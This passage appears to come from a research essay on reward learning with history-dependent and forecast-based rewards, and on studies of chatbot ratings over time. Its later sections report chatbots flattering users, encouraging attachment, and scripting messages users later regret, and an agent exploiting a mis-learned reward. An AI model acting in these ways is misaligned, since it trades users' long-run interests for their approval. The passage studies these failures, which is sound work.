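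The usual discounted sum rests on a similar assumption. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, derives a generalised form of discounting from seven axioms of rational choice. To state the axioms, he has to assume that preferences about the future don't depend on the time or on how the agent reached its present situation, which he calls Markov preference. Without this assumption, the same two futures could be ranked differently after different pasts. Someone might want that if only one of the pasts contained a failure to redeem.

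Pitis also sees a problem with asking people to compare finished trajectories. If an agent risked a disaster that didn't occur, it is unclear whether a judge should compare what happened or what could have happened. Dorsey disagrees with Hersch and Weltman on the same question in the case of the athlete who trains well and loses through a freak accident. If a judge gives that athlete's career a low score, we can't tell from the number alone whether the judge was considering what happened or what could have happened.

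### Putting the past into the present state

A standard solution is to add the relevant part of the history to the state. Suppose the state in year 6 records both the success and the earlier failure. Let an ordinary year earn 0, a failure −4, and a success 4, or 7 if the state records an earlier failure. The life nnannbnn now gets −4 + 7 = 3, and nnbnnann gets 4 − 4 = 0. The reward depends only on the present state, so it is Markov again. The counting argument no longer applies, because the window nnb in the first life is now "nnb, after a failure", which doesn't occur in the second.

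A reward machine is a small set of nodes with rules for moving between them, and the reward depends on the current node as well as on the latest event. *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (Rens and Raskin, 2020) illustrates this with a treasure hunt. An agent that finds a map, hires a guide, reaches the treasure and sells it to the second of two jewellers earns rewards of 10, 25, 90 and 35. An agent that finds the map, sells it to the first jeweller and then visits the second earns 10, 60 and 0. The second jeweller yields 35 in one case and nothing in the other because the machine is at a different node.

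To train an agent on such a reward, a developer pairs each situation in the environment with each node of the machine and treats every pair as a state. Rens and Raskin prove that any strategy has the same expected value in the combined system as with the original history-dependent reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms then work without modification. The example of failure and success needs only two nodes, one for people who have failed and one for people who haven't, however many years pass between the events.

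Storing the full history soon becomes impractical. If each year can be one of only three kinds, an 80-year life has 3⁸⁰ possible histories, or about 10³⁸. Pitis gives a rule for deciding what information can safely be discarded. Two histories can share a state if they end in the same situation and lead to the same ranking of every possible way of continuing. Someone who has failed might have more reason than someone who hasn't to choose a risky chance of success over a safe, ordinary future, and if so, their histories have to stay separate. The rule can still leave infinitely many distinct states.

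*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) describes an agent that chooses each day between work and play. Play earns 0.5 and work earns 0.3. For each day the agent has to wait, it halves the value of play but reduces the value of work by only a tenth. Playing once and then working forever is worth 3.20, compared with 3.00 for working from the start and 3.18 for playing on the first two days. So the agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. The next day it faces the same choice with the same rewards, so it puts work off again. It ends up playing forever, which is worth only 1.00.

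Each objective has an ordinary Markov reward, yet the best plan requires the agent to keep track of whether it has already played. Pitis proves that a Markov reward can't in general combine objectives with different discount rates and still satisfy some attractive conditions, including that the agent's preferences today about tomorrow's choice should match its preferences tomorrow. His remedy stores a weight for each objective. After a day of play, the weight on play falls to 0.5 and the weight on work to 0.9. Starting work is then worth 2.70 and playing again first is worth 2.68, so the agent works.

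Differing discount rates give a separate reason for history to matter, one that doesn't depend on a life's story or on later events redeeming earlier ones. This reason doesn't apply to the simplest additive view, in which a good year counts equally whenever it comes, because all the discount rates are then the same and Markov rewards can simply be added.

### What the extra memory costs

Someone has to know which facts to record. It is fairly easy to record whether a person has ever failed, but not whether their success grew out of the failure. The two-node machine would give its bonus to Velleman's struggling politician if he won the lottery, because a good year would follow the bad ones. To prevent this, the record needs different symbols for a success that grew out of the failure and one that merely came later, and somebody has to decide which occurred. In the treasure hunt, Rens and Raskin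 avoid this difficulty by assuming a labelling function that already turns situations and actions into events such as "map" and "guide".

The judge also has to see the recorded facts and be willing to use them. Adding "after a failure" to the reward model's input is useless if the person comparing clips never saw the failure, since their choices contain no information about how much it matters. The contractors who judged the Atari clips had instructions to ignore the past, so training on their answers would have done little to make a model give weight to it, however much of it the developers had put into the state.

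For chatbots, the computing side of this is fairly easy. A language model that serves as a reward model can read earlier text, as the one Han and colleagues trained did, and a developer could also give it a summary of the user's past. Getting the information for that summary is harder, because most of it isn't in any transcript. The nurse may ask about retraining in one conversation and never mention what came of it.

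The state in any year can include past events but not future ones. So if a success in year 6 redeems a failure in year 3, a judge who has to score each year as it happens can give the bonus for redemption only to the success.

### Learning which parts of the past matter

If nobody can list the relevant facts, a model might discover them from judgements of whole trajectories. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, tested this on five simulated tasks. Their model keeps a hidden state h, a short list of numbers that it updates at every step, and the predicted return is

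G = Σ R(situation, action, h)

Training adjusts the rewards and the rule for updating h together, so that the predicted totals match the labels. Each trajectory has only one label, so the model must learn which steps contributed to it and what information to carry forward.

In four of the tasks, an agent moves around a square for 100 steps, and the model's input contains the agent's position but no record of where it has been. The task called Key closely resembles the example of failure and success. A treasure zone gives one point per step, but only if the agent has already collected a key from another zone. In Charger, the treasure gives more points the longer the agent has spent charging. In Timer, the treasure takes away points for the first 50 steps and gives them afterwards, and in Moving, it slides from side to side. The fifth task adapts a game in which a spacecraft has to land, stay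 on the pad for 50 steps, then take off and hover.

The researchers used 5,000 trajectories for each of the four simpler tasks and 9,762 for the spacecraft. As a baseline, they trained a model that scores each step independently and adds up the scores, following the usual assumption in reward learning. On the Key task, the baseline's mean squared error in predicting the total was 7.76, compared with 0.39 for the design that did best on average across the tasks. Although that design was given no information about keys, its hidden states formed separate groups for the steps before and after the agent collected one.

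Early and colleagues then trained agents on the learned rewards and let them see the hidden state. With the best design, these agents nearly matched agents given the true reward and the true hidden information, and outperformed them on Timer and the spacecraft task. Agents given the true reward but only the unaugmented state performed poorly. An agent therefore needs both a correct reward and the history on which that reward depends. A chatbot that doesn't know about the nurse's earlier failure can't adapt its advice to it, even if training rewarded it for doing so.

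These results make a good case that trajectory labels can reveal a missing fact, but the conditions were favourable. A program calculated all the labels from the true reward, and exact totals carry more information than the comparisons that people find easier to give. To test the effect of mistakes, the researchers swapped labels between trajectories in the four simpler tasks. On all but one measure, they had to swap at least 30% of the labels before the best design performed as badly as the additive baseline with perfect labels. Real judges' errors may be less random than these swaps, though.

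The team also knew in advance that two numbers would be enough to represent the hidden state, and they chose the trajectories to include the important events. In half of the trajectories for the Key task, the agent collected the key and then reached the treasure. A collection of real careers might contain few clear cases of redemption, and many kinds of fact could matter. Even in simulation, training sometimes failed. On the spacecraft task, the reported errors cover only the best five of ten models for each design, because many of the others got stuck during training.

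Another difficulty is that the hidden state can represent the judge's biases. If people rate a holiday mainly by its last day, the model may treat this habit as part of what makes a holiday good. Early and colleagues note that the mathematics is the same either way, and they leave open whether an agent should maximise ratings that include such biases.

In principle, comparisons can replace numerical labels. Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*, give an algorithm that learns a reward machine by asking a teacher which of two whole sequences is better. The algorithm also proposes complete machines, and the teacher responds to an incorrect one with a sequence it gets wrong and the correct value. The algorithm is guaranteed to find the smallest correct machine, with the number of questions growing polynomially, but only if the teacher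 ranks all sequences consistently and can spot any error in a proposed machine. A version that instead checks proposed machines on a sample of sequences gives an approximately correct answer with high probability.

Another approach lets the agent learn by experiment. In *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* by Rens, Raskin and colleagues (2020), the agent works out which sequence of events would be most informative, tries to bring it about and observes the rewards. If the rewards differ from what its current reward machine predicts, it resumes learning. The method relies on resetting the world to its starting point to try a different sequence. A nurse who became a programmer at thirty can't go back ten years later and try staying in nursing, and each observation of her career takes ten years to collect.

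## Can a judge of a short clip supply the missing future?

Judges of a short clip don't need to wait for the outcome if they score the clip by where it is heading. A chess player can recognise a lost position long before checkmate, and anyone who sees two seconds of a car speeding towards a wall can predict the crash. Likewise, a rater who spends a minute reading the chatbot's advice to the nurse could score it by what will probably happen over the next ten years, so the score would include a ten-year forecast.

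People do seem to account for what comes after a clip to some extent. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) points out that the reward models of Christiano and colleagues learned to reward situations that were only likely to lead to reward later, although the formula behind those models has no term for a forecast.

### Three ways to score a clip

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compare two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. One clip ends just before a bad crash. In the other, the car starts on course for a crash but escapes with a scrape. The first clip's rewards add up to 0 because nothing bad has happened yet, while the scrape lowers the second clip's total. Judges who went by this total, called the partial return, would prefer the clip in which the car is about to crash.

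Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret, which measures how far behaviour falls short of the best possible. Marklund and Van Roy propose bootstrapped return, which adds a forecast to the rewards in the clip. Write Σr for the rewards inside the clip, V(s) for the total reward the judge expects after situation s, and V*(s) for the expected total if the agent acts optimally from s onwards. Then

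partial return = Σr

regret = V*(first situation) − [Σr + V*(last situation)]

bootstrapped return = Σr + V(last situation)

Suppose a crash costs 100 points, a scrape costs 5, and the judge's forecasts are correct. These numbers are only an illustration.

| | Heading for the wall | Escaping with a scrape |
|---|---|---|
| V* of the first situation | 0 | −5 |
| Rewards in the clip | 0 | −5 |
| V* of the last situation | −100 | 0 |
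| Partial return | 0 | −5 |
| Regret (lower is better) | 100 | 0 |
| Bootstrapped return | −100 | −5 |

Regret and bootstrapped return both favour the escape, but they don't always rank clips the same way. A car cruising along an empty road has a regret of 0, the same as the escape, but its bootstrapped return is 5 points higher. The difference arises because bootstrapped return depends on how good the situation was, while regret measures only how well the driver handled it.

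When chance is involved, Knox and colleagues define regret by the quality of the decision. They add up V*(s) − Q*(s, a) over the steps, where Q*(s, a) is the expected total from taking action a and acting optimally afterwards. Buying a lottery ticket is then a mistake even in a clip where the ticket wins.

### Do people judge by regret?

To find out, Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and taught them a game in which a van makes deliveries on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50, and either one ended the game. Each move subtracted 1 or 2 points depending on the road surface, a coin added 1, and a roadblock subtracted 1. Participants practised the game, then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After excluding people who misunderstood the task or weren't paying attention,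 the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 people.

They measured how well each formula predicted these choices by its average log loss, where lower is better. Giving both clips a 50% chance every time yields 0.69. Partial return scored 0.62 and regret scored 0.57, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 54% and 57% for the chosen clip. Regret therefore described the choices better, but neither formula predicted individual choices well.

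In another test, limited to pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to choose the clip that did more to improve the van's prospects, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. This is good evidence that they were considering what would happen after the clip ended. When there were few choices to train on, regret also led to near-optimal driving more often than partial return did, though both did well with plenty of choices.

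The participants had unusually good conditions for looking ahead, since they knew all the rules, had practised and could see the whole map. Knox and colleagues made the task harder in one respect by designing the game so that bad moves were easy to spot but the best route was hard to work out. Even so, participants only had to imagine a short drive across a grid, whereas a rater who reads career advice has no comparable map.

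### What choices by regret can reveal

Knox and colleagues also prove that regret has a theoretical advantage over partial return. A preference model is identifiable if unlimited comparisons, covering every pair of clips of some fixed length, would always be enough to recover a reward with the same optimal policies as the judge's own. Regret is identifiable, while partial return can fail in several ways.

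For example, suppose an agent can stay safe for 0 points or take a gamble with equal chances of winning 11 and losing 10. The gamble is worth taking because it gains half a point on average. If the prize is 9 instead, it loses half a point on average. A judge who always chooses the higher partial return ranks a win above safety and safety above a loss in both cases, so these choices can't show whether the agent should gamble. A judge who goes by regret prefers both the winning and losing clips to the safe one when the prize is 11, and prefers the safe clip to both when the prize is 9.

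Comparing clips by partial return can also fail to show whether an agent should finish its task. An agent that loses a point on every step until it reaches a goal should get there quickly, but one that gains a point on each of those steps should never arrive. Comparing clips of equal length by partial return gives the same results in both cases. If each clip contains only one step, as in chatbot training, the choices contain no information about the discount factor, which determines how much later rewards matter.

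The proof for regret works because a clip has zero regret exactly when every action in it is optimal, so the clips the judge likes best show what the best policy is. But the judge must already be able to recognise optimal behaviour, which is what people asking for career advice hope to learn.

### What the judge has to know

A forecast also depends on what the agent will do after the clip ends. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road far from it. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver. If a judge assumes perfect driving but the trained car is clumsy, the judge's preference for the short road can lead the car to drive off the cliff. In the paper's human study, changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly changed their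 preferences. Its simulations showed that it is often better for judges not to assume that the agent will act optimally.

Much of what happens after a chatbot gives advice depends on the user. Retraining may be an excellent plan for a nurse if she finishes the course, but a terrible one if she drops out with debts. A rater who has never met her has to guess whether she will finish, and the reply being rated may make the plan sound more likely to succeed than it is.

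*SP3O* (2026) objects that regret assumes the judge understands everything that could happen in the environment, and proposes a model in which the judge only has to understand what follows from the policy being evaluated. Judges could learn some of this by watching clips. That seems reasonable for a robot whose behaviour people can watch repeatedly, but people who rate advice don't usually see what users do with it.

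Another option is to train the judges. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught one group to calculate partial return in the delivery game and another to calculate regret, with ten people in each group and ten controls. Both kinds of training made people's choices fit the intended formula significantly better. In a further experiment, people learned a formula in the delivery game and then judged clips from a different game, involving a spaceship. Training in partial return carried over, but training in regret had no significant effect. The researchers suspect that learning regret and then a new game tired people out. If so, looking ahead may be difficult to teach as a general habit, even with simple games.

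### When the forecast becomes the reward

If chatbot raters do judge by regret, there is a good argument for training on single replies. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, note that developers usually interpret the reward model's score as a reward. But if raters judge by regret, the score estimates the reply's advantage, which measures how far it falls short of the best available reply once everything that follows is counted. A chatbot that always gives the reply with the highest advantage acts optimally for the long run without planning ahead, and the code is the same whether the score is interpreted as a reward or an advantage.

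So an optimisation horizon of one reply need not be a flaw if raters forecast correctly. But the direct evidence that people judge by regret comes from the delivery game, and it would be a large step to assume that raters can forecast how advice will affect someone's life.

Combining raters' forecasts with a longer optimisation horizon creates another problem when the learning algorithm mistakes those forecasts for reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) considers judges who go by bootstrapped return (the reward in the clip plus a forecast, V, of what follows) and an algorithm that assumes they go by partial return (the reward in the clip alone). The algorithm then rewards things that people value only for what they lead to. If the judges compare single steps from the same situation, the learned reward is V plus a constant. With longer clips,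 it is a mixture of the true reward and V.

Their example has three situations. An agent spends most of its time in an ordinary situation worth 0. From there it can reach an unpleasant stepping stone worth −1, which leads to a goal worth a large amount, say 100. It then returns to the ordinary situation for a long time, so that each round takes about 1,000 steps. An agent that keeps pursuing the goal earns about 0.1 per step. Now suppose the learned reward gives the stepping stone 5 points because it leads to the goal. The agent can then earn 5 per step under the learned reward by staying there forever, but its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result.

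A system trained this way might keep recommending courses to the nurse because raters liked courses for the jobs they lead to. The value of those jobs is counted twice, once by the raters and again by the algorithm when it plans ahead. Marklund and colleagues prove their result only for the three-situation example, and they acknowledge that their definition of mixing up rewards and forecasts is probably too strict for real settings.

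An exact advantage avoids this trouble because its highest value in any situation is 0, so the agent gains nothing by staying on the stepping stone. But if errors in an estimated advantage make the values around some loop of actions add up to a positive number, the agent may repeat the loop and never finish. Knox and colleagues found that using the estimated advantage as a reward, instead of choosing the action with the highest estimate, changed performance in only 75 of 1,080 simulated runs.

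### Learning goals from mistaken forecasts

How accurately a judge can assess regret depends on how well the judge knows the world. Marklund and Van Roy show this with a robot that has to reach a treasure on a grid as quickly as possible and loses one point per step. One clip shows a single step that ends at the left edge, and the other shows two steps towards the treasure. Their partial returns are −1 and −2, but most people would prefer the second. Someone who believed that leaving the grid on the left brought the robot back on the right would prefer the first.

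Suppose the judge believes this and is wrong. A learning algorithm that has the true map, and models the judge as knowing it too, will infer from the judge's regret-based choices that something valuable is at the left edge. With bootstrapped return, the algorithm can instead attribute the choices to a high forecast V at the left edge and leave the reward r on the treasure, separating the judge's goals from the judge's beliefs.

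Marklund and Van Roy's Alignment Theorem states when this works in general. Let ≽ be the person's preferences between lotteries over infinite trajectories, and let ≽ₚ be their preferences between clips of any finite length. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- **Reward representation.** Some reward r(s, a) expresses ≽, meaning that the person prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected total reward. (Technically, the comparison uses discounted totals as γ approaches 1.)
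- **Alignment.** The person imagines that the future unfolds according to some policy π and some transition probabilities P. They prefer clip h to clip h′ exactly when they prefer the lottery that starts with h and continues in the imagined way to the one that starts with h′.

It follows that there are functions r and V such that

h ≽ₚ h′ if and only if Σr(h) + V(end of h) ≥ Σr(h′) + V(end of h′)

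and that for any r and V which fit the person's choices in this way, r on its own expresses ≽. In words, preferences between short clips settle preferences between infinite futures, and π and P can be completely wrong about the world.

A judge's forecast of what follows a clip enters the clip's score only once, at the end. If two clips end in the same situation, the forecasts cancel and the choice depends only on the rewards inside the clips. These comparisons show what the judge wants, but learning what the judge expects requires clips that end in different situations.

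In a simulation, two artificial judges wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 5 × 5 grid, but one wrongly believed that the grid wrapped around. From clips of length three, the algorithm recovered the same reward from both. The typical error fell to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, after about 15,000 comparisons. Making the forecasts larger relative to the rewards slowed learning significantly, while comparing only clips that ended in the same place sped it up. The experiment shows that the method works if people judge according to the formula, but it doesn't test whether they do, because both judges were built to follow it.

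This is a better prospect for long-run value than regret, because raters who know little about the job market could still convey that secure and enjoyable work matters, and a system that knew more could predict which advice leads to it. But the clips have to include the things people care about. Raters would have to compare stretches of life with secure jobs to stretches without them, and comparisons of chatbot replies don't show either kind.

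A rater's choices between single replies also cannot separate the reward for a reply from the forecast of what follows it. This is an inference from the formula, not a published result. Suppose the choices imply that a reply is worth 6 points. That could be 5 for being pleasant to read and 1 for its expected benefits, or 1 for being pleasant and 5 for the benefits. Both splits fit the choices equally well, because two different replies to one prompt never leave the conversation in the same state, so comparing them does not cancel out the forecasts.

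### Applying the theorem to a life

The reward representation assumption conflicts with the shape-of-a-life thesis unless the state includes the relevant history. In the life nnannbnn, used again here, a failure comes before a success, and in nnbnnann it comes after. Both lives contain the same years and end with an ordinary one, so they have the same Σr and the same V. Their bootstrapped returns are therefore equal, even if the judge sees each life from beginning to end. A judge's foresight can supply delayed value, but it doesn't help the formula represent trajectory-level value.

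The alignment assumption requires that, in the future the person imagines, the long-run share of time spent in each situation does not depend on where that future starts. Marklund and Van Roy interpret this as a belief that each clip has only a temporary effect. That belief is reasonable for a robot on a grid, where one wrong turn makes no difference after a thousand steps, but not for some human choices, which change the rest of a person's life.

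Suppose a year as a nurse is worth 5 points, a year as a programmer is worth 6, and nobody switches careers after choosing one. Over an infinite future, the difference in total points grows without limit, so measuring both careers against the same average can't give a finite V for each. If we instead measure each career against its own average, every year in either career gets a relative reward of 0 and the difference disappears.

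A defender of the theorem could reply that the condition holds if every life ends in the same final state, death, with no further reward, because almost all of every infinite imagined future is then spent in that state. Even a forty-year career would count as transient. I think the theorem would then apply, but the method still wouldn't be practical, because V would have to include up to forty years of consequences, and in the simulation larger forecasts made the reward harder to learn.

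### Written principles

Developers can also write principles based on what they know about people's long-run interests and have judges follow them. They might tell the judge, a person or another language model, to favour replies that serve the user's long-term interests over replies that only please the user now. With a principle this broad, the judge has to include V in the score without being told what V is.

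A more specific principle can supply part of the forecast. Suppose research found that students who get hints remember more a month later than students who get answers. A principle favouring hints would let raters use that finding to judge a single reply, which is better than relying on each rater's foresight. But the finding would be an average, and a hint may be wrong for a student whose exam starts in ten minutes. A principle about careers would be even less able to settle whether a particular nurse should retrain.

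It is also uncertain how much a written instruction changes people's judgements. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reworded the question that judges answered about each pair of clips to encourage them to use a particular formula, but this had significant effects only for some formulas in some settings. They also cite research showing that annotators have a lot of discretion in interpreting principles such as helpfulness and honesty, and that their judgements often differ. "Long-term interests" seems at least as open to interpretation.

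The main objection is that the judge still usually scores one output at a time. Suppose a chatbot drafts a difficult message to the user's sister. This may help once, but if the chatbot has drafted every difficult message for two years, the user may have lost the ability to have these conversations without it. A judge who sees one draft can't tell whether it is the first or the two-hundredth, so a principle about such drafts would either rule out the useful first one or allow all two hundred. Judging longer stretches of interaction would reveal the pattern, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, developers have not yet widely built multi-turn interactions into training.

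## Do immediate ratings of chatbots diverge from later judgements and outcomes?

If raters could forecast well, their ratings straight after a conversation would agree with their later ones, and highly rated chatbots would tend to leave people better off. Several research groups have recently tested this by questioning people again hours, days or weeks after they first used a chatbot.

People who discuss this research often treat three claims as one: that immediate ratings diverge from later judgements and outcomes, that training on the ratings widens the gap, and that the resulting harm lasts for years. A study can find a divergence without training a model. To show that training widens it, researchers have to compare systems trained on ratings with systems that weren't. To show that the harm lasts for years, they have to follow people for years, not just a month.

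### Rating the same conversation twice

The most direct test is to have people rate a conversation, then ask them again once they have had a chance to use the answer. For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues built a browser extension that does this. When someone talks to a chatbot about one of nine topics, such as travel, homework or job applications, they see a pop-up where they can rate the conversation on five-point scales. If they later open an email on the same topic that shares enough words with the conversation, they see the original exchange in a second pop-up and can say whether they would now rate it differently.

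Eight people used the extension for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, and 71 of them received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Most ratings that changed got worse.

| Quality rated | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | Mean change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above 0.1 |
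| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | 0.083 |

Only the fall in trust is statistically significant at the usual threshold (p < 0.05). The researchers tested five qualities and don't mention correcting for multiple tests. With five independent tests, there is a 23% chance that at least one passes by luck.

The p-values also suggest that the results depend on very few people. If the 29 falls in clarity were independent, the p-value would be less than one in a hundred million. The reported value of 0.068 is what the standard approximation for this test gives when only four cases change, all in the same direction. So the tests probably compared each participant's averages. That would be sensible, since ratings from the same person tend to be similar, but it leaves at most eight data points.

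The interviews help explain why people changed their minds. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, and then learned from one of them that the policy had been repealed. Another, a teaching assistant, read several papers after discussing a school project with a chatbot and raised his ratings for relevance and accuracy. Both based their later judgements on information they didn't have during the conversation.

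The method itself may have caused some of the changes. The second pop-up asks people whether they have changed their minds, which may encourage them to do so, and one participant said the repeated surveys had made her more wary of the chatbot's flattery. The study had no comparison group that rated conversations twice without using the answers in between. The emails don't prove that anyone acted on an answer. Homework accounted for 69% of the conversations, so the study provides little evidence about advice on how to live.

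### Four weeks with a warm or a cold chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, ran a much larger trial that tracked ratings over a month. They made five versions of a language model that differed in how strongly it tried to build a relationship with the user, by adding or subtracting different amounts of a fixed pattern of numbers in the model's internal activity. The warmest version joked, expressed simulated emotions and claimed to have had its own experiences, while the coldest was formal and distant.

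The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to these versions. Participants talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks and rated each conversation on scales from 0 to 100. In the first session, they rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had come to like the relationship-seeking versions less and the relationship-avoiding ones more.

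Helpfulness ratings, by contrast, showed no reliable difference between the warm and cold versions, and the comparison stayed stable throughout the month. How much an early rating misleads therefore depends partly on what users are asked. A developer who asked in week one how engaging the chatbot was would have overestimated the long-run appeal of warmth, but asking how helpful it was would have produced much the same answer in week one and week four.

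The warm versions were still ahead after twenty sessions, so a developer choosing on engagingness alone would have picked them from either the first ratings or the last. The overestimate matters when warmth has a drawback. If a warm chatbot were 7 points worse than a cold one in another respect that users care about equally, its initial 11-point lead in engagingness would outweigh that drawback, but its 4-point lead at the end of the month would not.

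Participants who used the relationship-seeking versions also became more attached to them. They scored about 6 points higher on both sadness when conversations ended and interest in seeking AI companionship in future. Sadness at endings increased over the month, even as people felt less understood by the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimate that this pattern appears in one extra person for every 23 who use a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

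People may keep coming back to a chatbot they enjoy less and less, which is a problem for developers who treat continued use as evidence of long-run benefit. However, the study measured wanting by how sad participants felt when conversations ended, and people also feel sad when they leave good friends. The average increase in this sadness came mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access.

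Opinions also changed with repeated use in a shorter trial, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026). Its 992 participants discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some used a chatbot that had access to their earlier conversations, some used one that had access to their answers to a survey, and the rest used one with no personal information. How competent and useful participants found the chatbot, and how close they felt to it, depended more on repeated exposure than on personalisation. But everyone had five conversations, so random assignment can't separate the effect of the conversations from that of answering the same questions every day.

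### Approval of conversations that may do harm

A user can also be pleased with a conversation that is leading them astray. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this in data from Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, which employed two of the four researchers. They used automated classifiers to find conversations with "disempowerment potential", which could lead someone to believe something false, hand over a moral judgement, or hand over a decision or action that ought to express their own values.

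One pattern resembled the example of a user who has a chatbot draft every difficult message. Over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, Claude wrote complete romantic messages, sometimes with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them, and users came back each time to ask what to say next. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, the potential to distort someone's beliefs about reality, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations sampled.

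To find out whether users liked such conversations, the researchers classified over 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of thumbs up than average.

The results differed when the transcript showed signs that the harm had already happened. Approval was still above average where users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average where they had acted against their own values or accepted a moral judgement that wasn't really theirs. Sharma and colleagues attribute this difference to regret. People who had sent a message drafted by Claude sometimes returned to the conversation to say things like "it wasn't me", whereas people who had accepted a conspiracy theory usually still believed it. A rating can therefore reflect bad consequences if they occur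 before the user gives it and the user recognises them as bad. Collecting ratings later would help with regretted messages but might not help with false beliefs.

The study didn't compare early and late ratings by the same people, and the researchers couldn't follow users from one conversation to the next. Most of the flagged conversations were only potentially harmful. People who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less directive reply. Someone who asks for a script and gets one has reason to be pleased, whether or not the script does any damage.

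Experiments can address some of these problems by randomly assigning people to different replies. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users or flatter them too much. Across 11 models, chatbots endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. When the community on an online forum had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models' replies described the writer as not at fault in 51% of cases on average.

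The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In the more realistic one, 800 participants each spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own life with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic one were afterwards more convinced that they were in the right, by about 1 point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by about half a point. They also rated its replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The effects on judgements and willingness to make amends were larger in the other experiment, in which participants read about an imaginary dispute and judged it from the user's point of view.

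This is good evidence that raters reward flattery that changes how they see a conflict. It is less certain whether the flattery made anything worse, because the researchers measured intentions straight after the conversation and didn't check who later apologised. In the live experiment, they also had only the participant's side. They chose types of conflict in which outside observers tend to blame the person asking, but some participants may have been in the right, and a chatbot that encouraged them to apologise wouldn't obviously have been better for them.

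### Well-being a few weeks later

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, followed up with participants to ask what they had done after talking to a chatbot. They recruited a representative British sample of 2,302 people. Most had a single 20-minute conversation about their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model then among the most widely used. A control group talked to the same model about hobbies and interests. About 95% of participants completed a second session two to three weeks later.

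By then, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group. People weren't much more cautious when more was at stake. Among those who got advice that an automated grader judged consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming, over 60% said they had followed it.

Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem had slightly lower well-being than those who had discussed hobbies, by 0.09 on the study's combined scale. At the second session, the difference was 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. Symptoms of depression or anxiety rose into the clinical range in 6–8% of people, and this share didn't differ reliably between the groups.

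An immediate measure of well-being would therefore have underrated the advice, at least relative to a chat about hobbies. Short-term feedback can penalise conversations that are uncomfortable at the time, although the common worry is that it overrates chatbots.

People who said they had followed the advice improved more than those who hadn't. This was just as true in the hobby group, so it may reflect the kind of person who follows advice rather than the quality of the advice. Every group talked to a chatbot, so the study shows that personal advice did no more for well-being than small talk, but not whether either was better than nothing. The safeguards were also stricter than usual, because a second model checked every reply and replaced any it flagged as harmful.

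Two or three weeks is also a short time to judge some kinds of advice. If the nurse had taken part and followed advice to retrain, she would have been at the start of a miserable year when the second session took place. We could have learned little from a low score at that point about whether the advice was good.

The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues is a better test of sustained use. Relationship-seeking versions left people in a more positive mood after each conversation than relationship-avoiding ones, by about 2.5 points out of 100, but this benefit shrank over the month. At the end of the month, the trial detected no difference in emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general well-being. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so the trial was large enough to detect an effect of ordinary size. For social health, which covers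 loneliness and social connection, the interval ran from −0.02 to 0.10.

Conversation topic made a small difference. Participants assigned to discuss personal and emotional matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than those assigned to discuss politics. The gap may reflect a missed benefit from the personal conversations rather than harm. In a separate study, other people from the same pool had a single conversation and answered the questions again a month later. Compared with them, the politics group had improved and the personal group was about the same. This comparison is only suggestive, because people weren't randomly assigned between the two studies.

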